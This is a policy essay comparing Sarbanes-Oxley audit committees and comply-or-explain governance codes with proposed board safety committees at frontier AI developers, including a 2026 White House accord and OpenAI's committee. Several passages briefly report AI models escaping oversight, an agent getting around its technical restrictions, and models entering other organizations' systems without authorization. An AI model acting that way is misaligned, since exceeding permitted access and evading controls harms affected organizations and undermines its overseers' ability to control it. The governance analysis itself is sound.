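| Quality of financial reporting, dated 2003 or later | 1 | 5 |

Romano rejects three of the four favorable early studies, which leaves one for full independence and two against. Drafts of some later studies were already circulating, but they were not reliable either. One team's 2001 draft reached the opposite result from its 2004 article. A careful reader in July 2002 would probably have concluded that nobody knew whether full independence helped, so Romano's claim that the research already showed the mandates would not work is too strong.

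Some of the entries can also be read another way. Romano lists Uzun and colleagues as finding no association between fraud and the share of independent directors. But the same entry reports more fraud where there were more "gray" directors, outsiders with ties to the company, whom the Act removed from audit committees. Klein's study detected no benefit from full independence but did not rule out a modest one.

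The complaint about ready-made proposals seems weak for audit committees. Regulators, exchanges and companies had debated them for more than sixty years, so they had received far more scrutiny than anything Congress could have invented that summer. The loan ban is a much better example of careless lawmaking. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the Act was unevenly drafted and not fully vetted, but argues that the attacks were so fierce because it contradicted a view popular among legal academics, that competition between states would produce good company law without help from Congress.

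Romano's best point is that Congress made the wrong feature compulsory, since expertise had better evidence behind it than full independence did.

### Why reforms follow scandals

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) accepts that reform tends to pass only after a crash but draws the opposite conclusion. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organized, so in normal times smaller, richer interest groups dominate the writing of financial law. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organize the investors. Once the crisis passes, the industry regains its influence, and the reform is weakly implemented, timidly enforced and eventually repealed in part. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

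Romano and Coffee largely describe the same events but disagree about the people who push reforms through in a crisis. Romano sees them as opportunists who exploit a panic, while Coffee sees them as the only people who ever get investors a hearing. The history of audit committees supports Coffee on one point, since the SEC rejected a detailed proposal for a federal mandate in 1988, when there was no comparable scandal.

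Coffee's account also weakens one of Romano's inferences. No state required fully independent audit committees before 2002, and Romano takes this as a sign that there was no real demand for them. But if investors are as badly organized as Coffee thinks, many of them could have wanted such a rule without any state adopting it.

### The cheap rule and the expensive one

Most complaints about the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley are about section 404's internal control reports, especially the auditor's opinion that section 404(b) requires. The audit committee rule costs much less. Its main direct expense is directors' time. Romano, citing early figures from Linck and colleagues, reports that small companies' payments to outside directors rose from $7.25 to $9.76 per $1,000 of sales between 2001 and 2004, an increase of about $50,000 a year for a company with sales of $20 million. At large companies the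 rise was only 20 cents per $1,000. These figures overstate the cost of the committee rule, because directors' pay also rose for other reasons, including the greater risk of the job.

Section 404 was different. The SEC first estimated that it would cost companies an average of $91,000 each, according to a passage quoted in The American Spectator's *Time to Reform Sarbanes-Oxley*, a critical opinion piece. That estimate was far too low. In a survey Romano cites, finance chiefs expected the auditor's work on controls alone to raise audit fees by an average of 38 percent. Large companies also expected to need about 35,000 hours of staff time, and small ones 1,150 hours, although only ten small companies answered.

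Small companies paid much more in proportion to their size. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites a 2006 GAO report that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. Some of that gap would exist without the Act, because even a small audit has fixed costs. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) again found that larger companies spend more on compliance in total, but that the burden is heavier for smaller ones.

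The costs of section 404 fell from their early peak. Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, a statement to a House subcommittee, credits a 2007 auditing standard that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. Adjusted for inflation, audit fees were nearly flat from 2012 to 2021. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Working?*, a 2013 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti found that 75 percent of companies spent less than $1 million a year on complying with the Act, but that costs had risen over the previous year.

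It is less clear whether the Act drove companies off the stock market. One study that Romano cites found that the number of companies going private almost doubled after the Act, and that small companies were particularly affected. The number of companies filing domestic reports with the SEC fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Coates replies that new listings had their best year ever in 2021, long after the Act took effect. One boom year can't show how many companies would have listed without the Act, but it makes it hard to argue that the Act is a major barrier to listing.

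### Benefits that don't appear on an invoice

A company knows what it paid its auditor, but nobody can count the frauds that a committee or a control prevented. *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Coates 2007) argued that the Act was imperfect but would probably bring net benefits in the long run. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014) reviewed 120 papers and still could not produce a total, and it described a full numerical comparison of costs and benefits for financial rules as "aspirational, rather than feasible". In surveys, people who deal with the Act usually say it helped. In 2005, 83 percent of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that it had increased investor confidence, but only 33 percent agreed that it had reduced fraud.

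Researchers have also looked for an answer in share prices. If investors expected the Act to cost more than it was worth, prices should have fallen on days when it became more likely to pass. Zhang (2007) found that they did, and concluded that investors probably saw the Act as bad for business. Li, Pincus and Rego (2008) found that prices rose on days that settled what the Act would contain or how firmly the SEC would enforce it. They rose more at companies that had shown more signs of manipulating their earnings, as one would expect if investors thought the Act would stop the manipulation.

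The two studies disagree partly because the summer of 2002 was a bad time for this kind of test. WorldCom's fraud and the Act's progress were in the news together, so a fall in prices could be a reaction to either. The Act also covered nearly every listed company, which left few unaffected American companies for comparison. Li and colleagues' result on manipulated earnings is somewhat more convincing because it comes from comparing companies on the same days. But both studies valued the whole Act. Most large companies already had committees close to the new standard, so the committee rule probably accounted for little of the price movement in either direction.

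### What regulators are loosening

Section 404(b) has followed Coffee's cycle closely. The SEC repeatedly delayed section 404 for the smallest companies between 2003 and 2009, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's opinion. Some members of Congress wanted to go further. But in 2011 SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, Claims Journal (2011) reported. Congress still exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and the SEC (2020) later exempted more low-revenue companies.

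Pressure for further cuts has grown since 2025. In June 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the cost of the Act, mainly about section 404(b), as Ho reported. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor's opinion only from its top category of companies, and to make that category harder to enter. The minimum value of publicly held shares would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, and the minimum time as a reporting company from 12 to 60 months (Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026)). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) acknowledges that the auditor's opinion makes companies' own reports on their controls more reliable, but argues that the burdens of being public should be reexamined.

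The proposal, which was still pending at the end of October, would cut the number of companies that need an outside opinion on their controls by about 1,600, or 58 percent, according to a comment letter from the law professor Georgiev (2026). Even GE Vernova, an energy company with 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held shares, would be exempt because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. An AI developer that went public next year could also go five years without an outside opinion on its controls, whatever its size.

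The auditors' regulator, the PCAOB, is easing some rules too. In June 2026 it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved an amended quality control standard in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

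Whatever its faults, the audit committee rule has lasted. It has largely escaped all this, and the SEC's 2026 proposal is aimed at other requirements. The rule has probably survived partly because it costs companies little, so none would save much by lobbying against it.

### The critics' remedies in an AI law

In September 2026, senators were working on a framework for AI after a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight. These are roughly the conditions Romano warned about, and a safety committee copied from Sarbanes-Oxley is the kind of ready-made proposal that legislators add to a bill during a crisis. They could first ask which of the summer's failures a committee would have prevented. A committee might have heard from employees whose warnings executives ignored, but it would have done much less about an agent that got around its technical restrictions in an afternoon.

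Romano's preferred remedy is to make the board rules optional, so that shareholders could vote to opt out. This makes sense if the shareholders bear the losses from a bad choice. But if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who had no vote. Returning the matter to the states has the same problem. Romano expects states to compete for companies by offering rules that make the companies more valuable, but a rule can do that by leaving the risk with people outside the company.

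Exemptions would also need a different basis. Sarbanes-Oxley exempts small or new companies, on the theory that they have less money for compliance and fewer investors at risk. But a company's size and age are weak evidence of how dangerous its models are. An AI law could base its exemptions on what the models can do, though someone would have to test them first.

The main argument against waiting for better evidence is that some harm can't be undone, for example once criminals have copied a dangerous model. If conclusive evidence for a safety committee is likely to come from a disaster, demanding that evidence amounts to accepting the disaster. Acting early can be worthwhile even if the committee probably won't help. Suppose committees at six developers cost $5 million each a year, and the accident they might prevent would do $100 billion of damage. The committees would pay for themselves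 if they lowered the yearly chance of that accident by 0.03 percentage points.

But the same calculation would justify almost any cheap measure, including a committee that reassures everyone without checking anything. The need to act quickly also doesn't justify making the details permanent. Romano points out that Congress took more than sixty years to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, a 1930s banking law that she considers harmful.

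Romano proposes that laws passed in an emergency include a sunset clause, so that they lapse after a few years unless Congress renews them. If Coffee is right about the cycle, though, the renewal vote would come just when the public had lost interest and the industry had recovered its influence, and companies that wanted the law gone would only need Congress to do nothing. It would be safer to keep the basic duty to have a committee until Congress repealed it, and let only the detailed rules expire.

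Mandatory review has less of this problem. Romano suggests a review after three or four years, perhaps by an outside panel, because an agency that has built up a program will rarely recommend ending it. Three years is a long time in AI, so the first review should probably come within 18 months. There are too few frontier developers for the panel to run the kind of statistical comparison that researchers ran on thousands of listed companies, so the law would have to make each committee keep a record of its requests and their results, and give the panel access to it.

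## Would a comply-or-explain code work as well as a law?

Romano wanted shareholders to be able to opt out of the Act's board rules. Similarly, Britain has had a governance code since 1992 that companies may depart from if they publish their reasons. The code has changed how most large British companies organize their boards, but it has had much less effect on companies that depart from it without good reason.

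### Calder in London

Suppose Calder Pumps were listed in London and wanted its recently retired finance chief on the audit committee. The UK Corporate Governance Code calls for every member of that committee to be an independent non-executive director. Calder could appoint the finance chief anyway, but its annual report would have to disclose that it did not follow the Code and explain why.

Calder might write that the board believes the arrangement is in the company's best interests, but any company could write that about any arrangement. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the Code and oversees auditors, describes a better explanation in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026). Calder would give the background, make a convincing case for this person, admit the risk that they would be reviewing accounts they had helped prepare, describe what the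 other directors will do about that risk, and state when the arrangement will end.

Shareholders are then supposed to decide whether the explanation is good enough; no regulator does. If they are unhappy, they can complain, vote against directors or sell their shares. In 2011 the European Commission suggested letting regulators intervene when explanations were inadequate. According to *UK regulator endorses comply or explain* (Hamilton, 2011), the FRC feared that regulators would usurp the shareholders' right to judge. Investors have their own voluntary code, the Stewardship Code, which had 191 signatories in July 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *FRC publishes latest UK Stewardship Code signatories list*).

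### What is law in Britain and what is advice

The Cadbury committee wrote the first code in 1992, after a run of British corporate scandals. It called for an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors. The Combined Code of 1998 added that a majority of those directors should be independent, and a revision that took effect in 2004 tightened the definition of independence. The current version, the 2024 Code, took effect in January 2025.

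Britain has also made part of the audit committee requirement law, mostly because of EU directives it kept after leaving the EU. *DTR 7.1 Audit committees*, a rule from the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, sets the minimum requirements.

| Requirement | Status in Britain |
|---|---|
| A majority of independent members and an independent chair | Binding |
| Every member independent | In the Code, so a company can depart from it and explain |
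| A member competent in accounting or auditing, and a committee that as a whole knows the company's sector | Binding |
| The committee runs the selection of the auditor and recommends a firm | Binding |
| Only the committee negotiates the audit fee and the scope of the audit | In a 2014 order for the largest companies, which the competition regulator provisionally decided in August 2026 to remove |
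| A published statement of any departures from the Code | Binding |
| A convincing explanation | Left to shareholders |

British law therefore requires only the independent majority that Klein's evidence supports, and leaves full independence to the Code. Calder could legally appoint its former finance chief to the committee as long as most of the other members were independent.

The committee's power over the auditor is less secure. *The Statutory Audit Services for Large Companies Market Investigation* (2014), an order from the competition regulator, the CMA, required companies in the FTSE 350 share index to put their audits out to tender at least every ten years and barred managers from negotiating the audit fee. In its *Strategic Review of Market Remedies* (2026), a letter to the CMA, the FRC argued that other rules now had the same effect, and the CMA proposed removing the order in its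 *Provisional decision*. But the FRC's own comparison shows that the ban on managers negotiating the fee has no equivalent in the binding audit regulation. It appears only in the FRC's Minimum Standard for audit committees, which companies have no legal duty to follow.

The FRC expected its minimum standard for audit committees to operate on a comply-or-explain basis only until a new regulator had the power to enforce it (*Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment Audit Committee Minimum Standard*). In January 2026 the government abandoned the bill that would have created that regulator. The FRC can still take enforcement action against company directors only if they are accountants, as Gill points out in *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, and it relies on voluntary contributions from those it regulates for nearly 40 percent of its income. The minister responsible has promised to put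 the FRC on a proper statutory footing when parliamentary time allows (ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill*).

### What companies write when they don't comply

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) checked the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 against eight provisions of the Combined Code. Average compliance with a provision rose from 77 to 91 percent. The share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from more than 90 percent to 44 percent.

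The explanations were much worse. Companies gave no reason for 17 percent of their departures from the Code, although it required one. For most of the rest, they offered general statements that identified no particular circumstances. Roughly two in ten departures came with a specific reason that an outsider could check. The researchers did not ask whether those reasons made business sense, so two in ten is a generous count of good explanations.

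Companies also did not improve their explanations over time. Most repeated the same one each year until they switched to full compliance, which suggests that any investors who applied pressure were counting departures rather than reading the reasons. The FRC still complains about this, and it has also found companies that claimed full compliance while departing from a provision without disclosing it.

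Investors may have lost money by not reading companies' explanations. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5 percent a year more than those with poor explanations or none. When the researchers adjusted for company size and valuation, the difference rose to over 12 percent. That gap is suspiciously large, and the researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. They also chose companies that were in the index at the end of 2003, which leaves out any that had failed or shrunk by then.

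The supermarket chain Morrison shows when shareholders do act. In 2004 it had no non-executive directors and no audit committee, and departed from six of the eight provisions. Shareholders apparently didn't object while profits were good. After buying the rival chain Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history in July 2004, followed by three more. It appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005. By July 2005 its shares had fallen nearly 40 percent behind the market.

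Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found flexibility more useful for audit committees than in some other areas. Companies explained more than 90 percent of their departures from the audit committee provision, and they gave a specific explanation more often than none at all. The researchers concluded that Britain would lose little by making some rules about the whole board compulsory, but that flexibility might be worth keeping for audit committees. But their measure compares specific explanations only with missing ones. Most explanations fell in between, and counting the vague ones as failures would make flexibility look much less useful.

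Recent reviews are mixed. The FRC (2025) found that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific reasons for departing from the Code. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 companies departed from at least one provision, up from 25, and that the quality of explanations was inconsistent. The two reviews used different versions of the Code, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean boards are getting worse. The FRC also found that reports too often described what a board had discussed without explaining what changed as a result. An outsider would need that information to tell whether a committee was working or merely ceremonial.

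### Wirecard and the EU's exceptions

The EU has required audit committees by law since the 2000s, but has allowed several alternatives to the standard form. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006) covered "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. It required only one member to be both independent and competent in accounting or auditing. Countries could let the whole board do the committee's work at smaller companies, or accept another body with equivalent functions.

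A 2014 amendment, in *Article 39 Audit committee*, raised the minimum number of independent members to a majority and required the committee as a whole to know the company's sector. Countries could still waive the independence requirement if every committee member sat on the company's board or supervisory board, and Germany did. German law also let the supervisory board do the audit committee's work itself, while the national governance code recommended a separate committee on a comply-or-explain basis.

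The payments company Wirecard departed from that recommendation for years. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, without an audit committee. The missing committee was an obvious warning sign for investors who cared about the code, but they kept buying the shares. Wirecard set up a committee in 2019. That October, after the *Financial Times* reported evidence of fraud, the supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG could not verify much of the company's reported revenue. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

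An earlier audit committee might have missed the fraud too, as the external auditor did for years. Even so, Germany stopped relying on its code for this, and since 2021 the law has required public-interest companies to have an audit committee, with one expert in accounting and another in auditing. Through the committee's chair, members can also get information directly from the heads of certain departments. At Calder, this rule would let the directors question the head of internal audit without first asking the finance chief.

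### Toshiba's audit committee

Japan lets companies choose among three board forms. In the traditional one, shareholders elect statutory auditors, who attend board meetings and can investigate the company but are not directors and cannot vote. Since 2003, companies can instead replace the auditors with three board committees, for nominations, pay and audit, each with a majority of outside directors. Since 2015, they can also choose a single audit and supervisory committee, again with an outside majority. Japan's governance code, introduced in 2015, applies to all three forms on a comply-or-explain basis.

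Statutory auditors were a problem for the SEC when it wrote Rule 10A-3, because Sarbanes-Oxley defines an audit committee as "a committee (or equivalent body)" formed by and among the directors, and statutory auditors are not directors. Japanese companies listed in New York might have needed a second body to do the same job. The SEC let statutory auditors take the committee's place if they are separate from the board, management does not elect them, no executive officer is among them and the home country has standards for their independence. As far as local law allows, they must oversee the external auditor and meet the requirements for complaints, advisers and funding. This is stricter than comply or explain, because a company can use a different body only if that body does much the same job.

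Toshiba adopted the three-committee board early, in 2003. In 2015 an independent investigation found that it had overstated its profits by about ¥152 billion over roughly seven years, as its chief executives pressed divisions to meet unrealistic targets. Throughout that time, most members of Toshiba's audit committee were outsiders. But a former finance chief of the company chaired it, and the outside members did not know enough about finance and accounting to challenge him.

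The NYSE's three-year wait for former employees would have kept a recent finance chief from chairing Toshiba's audit committee, and a requirement for an independent accounting expert might also have helped. But Toshiba's committee already took the form that Japanese law prescribed, so the case is also a reason for caution about mandates. A law could have made Wirecard set up an audit committee years earlier, although it could not have ensured that the members asked hard questions.

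### Code against law

The most direct comparison favors codes. *Board reforms and firm value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2017) studied reforms in 41 countries, comparing companies before and after the reforms and with companies elsewhere. Reforms to board and audit committee independence raised market value, and comply-or-explain reforms raised it more than binding ones did.

Companies probably benefit from avoiding rules that don't suit them. But market value is a poor measure of honest reporting, and countries with active investors may be more likely to choose a code in the first place. Other international comparisons have found larger gains in market value under binding rules. Binding reforms also seem to account for more of the improvement in companies' environmental and social performance, which is closer to the concern about AI than market value is.

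British audit tenders suggest how much binding rules can change behavior. In 2013, 67 percent of FTSE 100 companies had kept the same auditor for more than ten years. After the CMA's order and EU limits on auditors' tenure, the share fell to 19 percent by 2024. The Code had asked large companies to hold a tender every ten years since 2012, so some of the fall might have happened without a law. Companies obeyed the rules, but their audits may not have improved, because a long-serving auditor isn't necessarily a bad one.

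### California's publish-and-follow law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets large developers write their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks but requires them to publish and follow what they write. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

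Ziosi (2026) describes the idea behind the law in *Trust but Verify*. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, because they have most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

In Britain, the FRC writes the standard and each company decides whether to follow it, whereas SB 53 lets each developer write much of its own standard but then requires the developer to obey it. A developer that promises two weeks of testing before every release and tests for two days has broken the law, but two days may be enough if it promised only "appropriate" testing. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, and California still has to settle how much detail to require.

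SB 53 also requires developers to describe the internal governance that will make sure they follow their frameworks. It does not require a safety committee or independent directors, so a company can assign the whole job to executives.

### Who would read an AI company's explanations?

A comply-or-explain code for safety committees would have some advantages. Nobody yet knows how large such a committee should be or what mix of expertise it needs, and explanations from companies that depart from the code could help answer those questions. There are also few enough frontier developers that a competent person could read every explanation in a week.

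A comply-or-explain code depends on readers who can act on a weak explanation, and such readers may be hard to find for AI developers. Investors can press a developer's board, but most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Researchers and journalists can criticize the explanation, and business customers can switch to another developer, although a customer who wants the most capable model may not care how the board is organized. British shareholders had votes and their own money at stake, yet most still seem to have taken little notice until profits fell. With a frontier model, readers might not take notice until there is a serious accident.

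A public agency would be better than shareholders at judging companies' explanations, provided it could reject an explanation and order the company to follow the default rule. The FRC's old objection is weak here, because shareholders have no special claim to judge risks to the public. The agency would need its own technical staff, and it should not depend on voluntary payments from the developers whose explanations it reviews.

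Even then, it would make sense to let developers explain departures from only some of the requirements. A developer might have a good reason for having a committee of four rather than five, or for using outside advisers instead of a resident biology expert. It is much harder to think of a good reason for having no committee, or for letting the executive who sets the release date choose its members.

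## Which of these arrangements do frontier AI companies already have?

Six frontier developers have promised to build a structure much like the one for overseeing a listed company's accounts. One of them, OpenAI, already has a committee of directors that can stop a release. No US statute appears to require such a structure or committee.

### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, known as the White House accord. Three of those companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,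 2026).

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What the company promises | Counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Internal controls over the accounts |
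| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Internal audit |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The external auditor's opinion on internal controls |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three layers, receive their reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | The audit committee |

On paper, the second layer goes beyond Rule 10A-3, which does not cover internal auditors. This layer resembles the internal audit function that Schuett recommends, but the accord does not require the team to be separate from senior management.

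Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's third layer, in which an auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This resembles the opinion on controls that section 404(b) requires. But an auditor at a large listed company also gives an opinion on the accounts themselves. The accord has no equivalent requirement for someone outside the company to assess whether its public claims about a model are fair.

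Suppose a developer's controls require a two-week test of hacking ability before each release, and an executive cuts one test to two days. The internal team should notice and object. If it doesn't, the external auditor may find the gap in the test logs and tell the directors, who are supposed to make sure someone fixes it. But the accord doesn't require the developer to delay the release for any of these checks. An auditor who visits once a year might discover the short test ten months after the release. If the developer ran the test for the full two weeks but the test was too easy, the auditor could truthfully report that the control operated as intended.

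### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). He used to chair the SEC, so he knows the audit committee rules well.

Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The News International's *Trump administration’s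 latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) overstates this commitment by saying that the companies must hold the meeting.

The order of the dates makes it hard to see the accord as a copy of Sarbanes-Oxley, because each company hires its auditor a month before the target date for the committee's meeting. If a company waits until January to set up the committee, management will already have chosen the auditor, which is the arrangement section 301 was meant to end. The directors could replace the auditor later if the company gives them that power. A company can easily keep management from making the choice by appointing the committee first.

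The auditor may also have little to audit at first, because the minimum standards are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The committee could meet on time and review a list of appointments and roadmaps without any independent finding on whether any control works.

The auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, but in the White House's December wording the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring the models is the company's own task under the first layer. An auditor who took it on could be judging their own work, a risk that Sarbanes-Oxley tries to reduce by banning auditors from services such as bookkeeping.

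All six companies have the same deadlines, and the reports from early December describe promises rather than completed steps. It is also unclear whose board has to act, because Elon Musk signed for xAI in September but the December statement lists SpaceX. If the committee belongs to SpaceX's board, its members will also be responsible for a rocket and satellite business.

### What the accord leaves out

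The accord calls for an independent committee but doesn't define independence. Each company can decide whether a director who takes consulting fees qualifies, much as boards could under the NYSE's 1977 rule. This matters more than usual because the signatories have ties to one another. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, and Nvidia sells chips to several of the others. Someone whose income depends on one signatory could be a poor choice to oversee another, and the accord has no rule for such cases.

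The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors. A company can choose an "auditor or evaluator", which could be an accounting firm that has never tested a model or a research group with no auditing experience. Some proposals would have the government license verifiers, but the accord does not require a license. It also does not state that the committee can choose the auditor, hire advisers or set a budget, and it gives employees no channel for complaints to the committee.

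The commitments also carry no penalty. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce them. A company that falsely told the public it had an auditor might face a case for deceiving consumers, but a company that missed the deadline and admitted it would risk little beyond embarrassment.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are complex and very hard for outsiders to examine. This is a reasonable worry about government inspectors, but it applies equally to the external auditors and part-time directors on whom half of the accord depends.

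The people involved disagree about how much the accord achieves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

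Audit committees spread slowly after the SEC recommended them in 1940, which gives some support to Pascal's view. The accord has a better chance than that recommendation did, because it has six named signatories and dates that anyone can check. But Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. Outsiders should be able to learn by February whether each committee has met, but it will be much harder to learn what its members asked for and whether they got it, which would be more informative.

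### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee predates the accord and has more formal power than the accord specifies. The company's board created it in May 2024 with four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. A committee can't check the person who decides on releases very well if he is a member, and in September 2024 OpenAI reorganized the committee without him.

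Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had the same four members in late 2025. They suit this job better than the members of most audit committees would, because Kolter can read a model evaluation as a specialist and Nakasone knows computer security.

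The members hold no management posts at OpenAI, but they might not pass a stricter test of independence. Quora's Poe service sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. The federal rule for audit committees would probably allow this, because it bars payments for advice and similar services, not ordinary trade between companies. A stock exchange's rules might not allow it, depending on how much money changed hands.

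The committee's place in the company changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation through its power to appoint and remove directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could have opposed the restructuring but instead signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that kept the committee at the foundation and set out the committee's powers.

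Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. This lets directors act because they think the limits themselves are wrong. Without this power, executives could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed the company's own tests, and the directors would have to show that someone had broken a rule.

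Putting the committee at the foundation gives it some distance from the company's investors, but less than the structure suggests, because most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect. Kolter was an exception. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer but isn't a member, and the memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors in that position.

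### Who decides on an ordinary release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ordinarily leaves the approval of each model to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, rather than to the committee. An internal group of safety staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive can reject. The committee can see how this process works, demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

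So a model release at OpenAI goes ahead unless the directors step in, even if the safety committee is just too busy to act. Audit committees have a stronger position on consulting by the auditor, because they must approve it in advance. A consulting contract can't go ahead if the committee is too busy to consider it.

This difference may matter when the directors hear about a serious concern too late. Suppose the safety staff recommend another month of testing and the chief executive overrules them three days before the release. The committee would have only those three days to learn of the dispute, understand it and agree on what to do. Requiring the committee's approval for every release would remove the time pressure, but it would make four part-time directors responsible for every product launch. A narrower rule could require approval only when the chief executive rejects the staff's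 recommendation, since that is when the directors' review is most likely to be useful.

### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has ever halted a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, and that release went ahead. In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press that it could ask for delays until the company had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential.

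An unused veto can be a good sign, because executives who expect the directors to stop a weak release may fix the problems first. It can also mean that nobody is willing to use the veto, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

OpenAI executives reportedly ignored staff warnings before the Hugging Face breach, which gives some reason to doubt that the committee has been an effective check. The committee had the power to intervene at the time. Neither Basu nor Duball mentions the committee in describing the New York Times report, although both accounts are brief and the committee may have acted in private. It would be most useful to know whether the warnings reached Kolter. If they didn't, the problem is how information gets to the directors, and a stronger veto would not solve it.

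Without revealing technical secrets, OpenAI could publish how often the committee has delayed a release or required changes. Even a yearly count would help, although a company might be tempted to inflate it with trivial requests.

### What other companies have written down

Other developers have different arrangements, such as the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. These arrangements are hard to compare because most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own published safety frameworks.

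In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already in use across the group would have scored 52 percent. Oversight by a board committee was only one criterion, so the totals can't show which companies had a working committee. A company could also raise its score by writing a better document. Still, the low scores suggest that a committee checking compliance with one of these frameworks would often have had very little to check against.

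The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about boards than the White House accord. It calls for developers of the most capable models to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks. A developer can give the job to a supervisory committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Smaller companies can give it to a single director. The code also calls for companies to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is similar to the funding that Rule 10A-3 guarantees to audit committees.

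The code is voluntary but, unlike the accord, it has a law behind it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to manage serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do. A developer can refuse to sign and prove its compliance by other means, so even in Europe a board safety committee isn't strictly compulsory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

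### Does any US law require a safety committee?

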